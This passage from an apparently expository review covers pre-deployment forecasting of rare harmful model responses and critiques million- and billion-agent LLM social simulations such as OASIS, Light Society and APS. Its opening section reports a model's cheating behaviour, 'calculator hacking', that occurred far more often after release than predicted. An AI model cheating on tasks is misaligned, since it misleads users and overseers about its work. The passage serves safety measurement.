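which reduces to the earlier formula if every request has the same p. Most of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, and a small test will probably not include the worst of them.

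The researchers therefore estimated the probability for every request in a small test, took the ten highest and worked out how the maximum should grow with more requests. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in 10⁸ attempts, and the riskiest of 10,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 when the number of requests grows a hundredfold, so it should halve again, to 2, with another hundredfold increase. The riskiest of a million requests would then succeed once in 100 attempts.

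Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability that any one of 90,000 requests would produce a harmful response. In tests of dangerous requests, 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would have cost too much. They also assumed that later requests would resemble those in the test, and that one response would not influence the next. The second assumption suits a chatbot that answers each user separately, but not agents that read each other's work.

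A developer can also avoid some of the extrapolation by testing a new model on a very large number of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. Across three releases, the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

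Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, a gap that arose mostly because their simulated environment differed from the real one. In 10,000 conversations, the chance of at least one case is 16 percent at the predicted rate and 97 percent at the measured rate. In a million conversations, at least one case is practically certain at either rate, but the expected number is 17 at the predicted rate and 352 at the measured rate.

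## Million-agent simulations and social networks of real AI agents

Cheap models are making it possible for researchers with enough computing power to run a million agents directly instead of extrapolating from small simulations. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, used a free model from the Chinese company Zhipu to make every decision for ten million agents over eight rounds. The run took 80 million model calls and nine and a half days.

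Most large simulations use shortcuts instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each agent behaves. A simulation can therefore reach a million agents by sacrificing something that affects the outcome more than the number of agents does.

### A million accounts for three hours

In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated a million accounts on a copy of the social network X. To reduce computation, they ran every agent on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and let only a small share of the agents act at a time. An ordinary account had a 1 percent chance of being active, and the run lasted 60 steps of three simulated minutes each. If the 1 percent applies to each step, ordinary accounts acted 0.6 times on average, and 55 percent of them never acted.

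Most real users are idle most of the time, so idle agents are realistic. Yang and colleagues found that they needed realistic activity patterns to reproduce how real posts had spread. But three hours with less than one turn per agent is too short to show whether a convention settles or a majority lasts.

In the million-agent run, one well-followed account posted true and false versions of four news stories. The false version led to more related posts in all four cases. Without a smaller run of the same experiment, we can't tell whether the result would have appeared with only a thousand agents.

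Two other OASIS experiments varied the number of agents. In the first, agents discussed whether a writer should risk everything on a great novel. The researchers questioned the same 196 agents each time, in populations of 196, 10,196 and 100,196. The answers were more varied with 10,196 agents than with 196, and a language model judge rated them more helpful. It rated the answers with 100,196 agents more helpful still.

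The larger populations also had a different mix of agents. The original 196 represented real accounts with many followers, while all the agents the researchers added represented invented ordinary users. The 196 may have given better answers because they read posts by a different kind of agent. A fairer test of population size would keep the proportion of the two kinds fixed.

The second experiment, on a copy of Reddit, used posts containing false statements. Each post started with one like, one dislike or no votes. With 100 agents, the first vote made no visible difference to the comments, but with 10,000, agents followed the herd by disagreeing more strongly with posts that had started with a dislike.

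The agents may not have become more prone to herding, though. A small group writes fewer comments, so a real difference is harder to detect. The first vote also affects who sees a post, because the simulator ranks posts by a version of Reddit's formula,

score = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀)/45,000,

where u and d are the numbers of likes and dislikes and t − t₀ is the number of seconds from a date in December 2005 to the time of posting. For a post from 2024, the second term is about 13,000 if likes outnumber dislikes, −13,000 if dislikes outnumber likes and zero if they are equal. Ten times as many net likes add only one point. So a single dislike sends a new post to the bottom of the ranking until other agents outvote it, and the number of agents available to do that depends on n.

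Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with real data on a much smaller scale, by reproducing 198 real cases of a post spreading on X, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30 percent, and the chains of reposts were too short. This is reasonable evidence about populations of a few hundred, but weak evidence about a million, where errors can build up more.

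### One answer for thousands of agents

Another shortcut is to ask the language model about types of people. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, built with a framework called AgentTorch. The researchers grouped the agents into archetypes, such as women of a certain age and income, and asked GPT-3.5 three times per archetype whether such a person would go to work that week. They used the share of yes answers as a probability, and a separate random draw decided whether each agent went to work. Each weekly decision took about 400 queries for the whole city.

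Agents of the same type can therefore behave differently, but they all share any error in the estimated probability. With three queries, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the model would say yes 10 percent of the time, there is a 73 percent chance that all three answers are no. No agents of that type then go to work, however many there are. More queries reduce this error, and Chopra and colleagues got better results with six queries per type than with three.

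They also compared archetypes with two alternatives on forecasts of unemployment and infections. The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Method | Agents (n) | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| A separate query for each agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Chopra and colleagues conclude that simulating the full population is crucial, since a larger population of agents following simple rules beat a smaller one whose agents were queried individually. But scaling the small simulation's results up to the whole city put it at a disadvantage, because each of its 300 agents stood for 28,000 people and one extra infected agent meant 28,000 extra cases. The method of making decisions also changed with population size, and a run of 300 agents using archetypes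 would have separated the two effects. Infection error differed by a factor of 30 between the two populations of 8.4 million, so population size can't be the whole explanation.

How much accuracy an archetype loses depends on the decision. In *Designing A Scalable LLM Agent Framework for Large-scale Urban Segregation Simulation*, Zeng, Yan and colleagues asked each agent 100 times where in a city it would go next. When all agents of a type shared one answer, that answer matched 4 to 13 percent of the time with the place an individual agent chose most often. An archetype predicts this decision poorly because it has no location or memory, and an agent's next destination depends on both.

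The OpenCity system puts similar agents into one prompt, which describes the group once and then gives each agent's memory and location separately. This matched the agents' favourite places 71 to 86 percent of the time with GPT-4o mini, and 96 to 97 percent with the stronger GPT-4o. Much of OpenCity's speed comes from sending many requests at once instead of waiting for each reply. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change what any agent reads.

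Zeng and colleagues also report that as they increased a simulated New York from 2,000 agents to 20,000, its pattern of income segregation came steadily closer to the pattern in real data on people's movements. They take this as proof that realistic segregation requires a large population.

Chance could also explain the result, because a place with few visitors can look segregated even if people choose places at random. Suppose half the city is rich and half is poor. A restaurant with two visitors has a 50 percent chance of serving only one group. With twenty visitors, the chance is about one in 500,000. Adding agents would lower the measured segregation even if every agent behaved as before. To test this, the researchers could take random samples of 2,000 agents from the finished run of 20,000 and measure segregation again. If the samples were as segregated as the original run of 2,000,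 the agents' behaviour need not have changed.

### A billion agents and a lookup table

The largest simulation of this kind has a billion agents. Guan, He and colleagues built it with a system called Light Society to study how opinions spread (*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, 2025). They collected about 400,000 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash on each topic, trained a small neural network to imitate them, and stored the network's predictions in a table, so the simulation runs without a live language model.

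The table takes four inputs: the speaker's profile, the listener's profile, and the current opinion of each. There are 10,000 profiles and three possible opinions, so the table has 10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million entries. The simulation has about a billion agents, more than the number of possible conversations, and about 100,000 agents share each profile.

The inputs do not include an agent's past conversations. This omission may be serious when simulating opinions. Itkin reproduced the polarisation seen in AgentSociety, a simulation of more than 10,000 LLM agents, and attributes it to the agents' memory. Guan and colleagues gave agents memories and let them talk freely, but used only 150 agents.

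Light Society's billion agents also can't set off a chain reaction. The best-connected 20 percent are influencers, who talk only to the other 80 percent. Those listeners don't talk to anyone, so influencers never change their minds, and a listener who does can't persuade anyone else. In Schelling's model, one agent's move can make another unhappy, and patches grow or stop growing because of such chains. Without these chains, simulating a billion agents mostly gives a very precise average.

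Guan and colleagues ran the simulation five times, and the shares holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01 percent of their value. They rightly present this as evidence that the results are highly reproducible. But if 800 million listeners each picked one of three opinions at random, the shares would vary by only about 0.005 percent. Almost any rule, right or wrong, would give nearly identical results each time if applied independently to that many agents.

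Other choices changed the results far more. The researchers tested five types of surrogate for Gemini. On the claim that AI will cause mass unemployment, the surrogates differed from Gemini by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points in how often listeners changed their minds. The researchers used the type with the smallest error for the billion-agent run. Switching the conversation from Chinese to French lowered the rate of opinion change by almost five percentage points on one topic and raised it by two on another.

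So did the network. In a separate experiment with 1,000 agents and live calls to a language model, opinions stayed evenly balanced when agents had about six contacts or fewer. With about 54 contacts, the number in a sample from a real friendship network, the population drifted towards scepticism. The billion-agent network gives each agent about six contacts on average before the links between influencers are removed. Its five matching runs can't reveal what would have happened with more. (The real sample may also exaggerate, because the researchers built it outwards from the best-connected user. The full network averages about 32 contacts.)

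Guan and colleagues also claim to have found a scaling law in a trust game. One agent decides how much of ten dollars to send to a stranger. The program triples the amount, and the stranger decides how much to return. As the researchers added agents, the gap between what younger and older agents sent became clearer and varied less between runs.

But the first agent makes its decision without seeing what anyone else has done. A million such agents are like a million separate interviews, so adding more makes the average more precise without changing the agents' behaviour. This is useful for detecting small differences, but it isn't an example of a large society behaving differently from a small one.

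### Checking the agents that nobody asked

When agents share answers or a surrogate replaces the language model, most agents act on a decision that the model never made for them. Agents also share answers in APS, which Zheng and colleagues designed to measure and correct the resulting error. They tested it on a simulated chemical attack on a subway. Over eight rounds, agents receive news, their own previous choice and a summary of their neighbours' choices, then choose among five responses.

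In each round, APS queries the language model about a selection of typical agents, called prototypes. The remaining agents get a blend of the answers from the prototypes most like them. A blend would fit agents with very unusual profiles badly, so APS always queries the model about the most unusual ones directly.

APS then audits a random sample of the agents who received a borrowed answer. Suppose borrowed answers suggest that 60 percent of a population will stay at home. The program queries the language model for 500 of these agents and finds that 55 percent would stay, although their borrowed answers also said 60. It lowers the estimate for the whole population by five points. In symbols, the corrected share choosing option y is

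p(y) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(y) + (1/n) Σ [aᵢ(y) − hᵢ(y)]/ψᵢ.

The first sum covers all agents and the second only those in the audit. Here hᵢ(y) is the probability that agent i's assigned answer gives to option y, and aᵢ(y) is 1 if the language model chooses y for that agent and 0 otherwise. ψᵢ is the probability that agent i is audited. Dividing by ψᵢ lets each audited agent stand for the similar ones that the program didn't check.

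In a population of 10,000, the audit cut the error from 0.075 to 0.019 with the same number of calls. The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the estimated and actual distributions of answers, which is zero when the two are identical.

The audit corrects the published total but does not change the individual agents. An agent with a wrong borrowed answer carries it into the next round, where it also affects what the agent's neighbours read. In one run, the error rose to 0.094 partway through and ended at 0.015, so a low final error does not mean the error was low throughout.

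Zheng and colleagues compared APS with full runs in which every agent queried the language model in every round:

| Agents (n) | Calls, as a share of the full run | Error in the final round | Agents with the same answer as in the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 37% | 0.011 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 0.014 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 0.021 | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.062 | 52% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.094 | 54% |

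For a question with two options, an error of 0.094 (using base-2 logarithms) is the difference between a 50–50 split and one of about 83–17. An error of 0.011 is the difference between 50–50 and 62–38. At ten million agents, APS still had a much lower error than a surrogate adapted from Light Society, whose error was 0.264.

The researchers queried a much smaller share of agents in the two largest populations and also switched to a different model there, so the table doesn't show that large populations are harder to approximate. Comparing the full runs of 3,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents with one another, instead of with APS, would show whether the outcome changes with population size.

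Zheng and colleagues stress that APS imitates a population of language models, which may not resemble people. This limitation matters less for claims about AI agents than for claims about people.

### A larger model is not a larger population

"Scaling up" a simulation can mean adding agents or using a more capable model. Adding agents reduces random variation in the results but doesn't correct the model's bias. Suppose 70 percent of people would accept an offer but the model accepts it 80 percent of the time. With a hundred independent agents, the simulated acceptance rate would typically fall between 76 and 84 percent. With a million, it would be almost exactly 80 percent, still 10 points too high. Only a better model could bring it closer to 70.

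Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, studied how much social simulation improves with better models. They did not train their simulated people to interact. Each model predicted answers to an international values survey, choices in psychology experiments, or how Americans in a long-running study would answer its next round of questions. The researchers compared 85 small models that differed mainly in size and training compute, then 35 larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters.

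Predictions improved steadily with compute on all three tasks, but not equally for every group. General ability explained 60 percent of the differences between models in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 6 percent for Pakistanis. It tended to matter least for populations that appear less often in the training text. A simulation of the whole world could therefore become more accurate on average while remaining inaccurate for much of its population.

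Predictions of some kinds of behaviour hardly improved. For about a third of the psychology experiments, including studies of risk-taking and of how people carry lessons from one task to another, scale alone seems unlikely to improve predictions much. Forecasts of people's lives improved, but slowly. The best model got 65 percent of answers right, and the researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much training compute.

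These results concern one simulated person at a time, and Ziems and colleagues leave interaction to future work. In Schelling's model, a patchwork city can become a divided one if each resident requires one more neighbour from their own group. A small improvement in how agents respond to each other could likewise change the outcome for a whole population, so a million-agent result from Llama 3 8B may not hold for a newer model.

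If the claim is about AI agents, a model that imitates people better isn't necessarily the right choice, because replacing the model that companies deploy with a more human-like one would change the population being studied.

### Platforms where the users are AI agents

Researchers can also study populations of AI agents that now exist outside the laboratory. Baumann and Starnini mention social media platforms populated by AI agents and security incidents caused by swarms of them. They also point out that LLM agents have an advantage over people as research subjects, because an agent responds to a given prompt in the same way in a test as in a population. However, outsiders rarely know the prompts used on a live platform.

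None of the simulations in this section has passed a test against such a platform. Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with posts by people, Zeng and colleagues used data on people's movements, and Chopra and colleagues used infections and employment in New York. APS is meant only to match a full run of the same model. Baumann and Starnini tested their forecasts on simulated networks. So there is some evidence that large simulations resemble human societies in certain respects, but these studies don't show that a small simulation of AI agents predicts the behavior of a large live population of agents.

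To make that comparison, a researcher would first have to decide which agents to count in n. The number of registered accounts could be far too high. On a platform with a million registered agents, 20,000 might post in a given week and 200 might write half the posts. Those 200 may be the ones to simulate, like the professional speculators in a stock market. OASIS has the same ambiguity, since a million accounts that each have a 1 percent chance of acting amount to about 10,000 active agents per step.

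The number of owners matters too. If one person runs 5,000 of the accounts with the same model and instructions, those accounts' posts will be much more alike than those of 5,000 agents with different owners. A trend among them might look like a custom spreading from agent to agent when it really came from one line in a shared prompt.

People may also be involved more directly, by telling an agent what to post or by writing the post and having the agent publish it. Counting posts can't distinguish these cases from an agent acting on its own. Suppose a small simulation predicts that agents will copy each other's slogans, and a slogan then spreads across the platform. The agents might have copied each other as predicted, or a few hundred owners might have found the slogan funny and told their agents to use it.

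Even with complete records, a single platform shows only one of the histories it could have had. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, separate populations of the same model favoured different songs, so the outcome on one platform could match a bad forecast or miss a good one by chance. Following the platform as it grows doesn't solve this, because one that goes from 10,000 agents to a million will probably also change its models, how it ranks posts and the kinds of owners it attracts.

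A platform divided into many separate forums would offer a better test. Researchers could compare dozens of forums with 100 active agents each to dozens with 10,000, and check whether the larger ones agree more often or settle on the same customs. Agents would have to be assigned to forums at random, which only the platform's operator could do. Otherwise, the larger forums might just be the ones with more popular topics.
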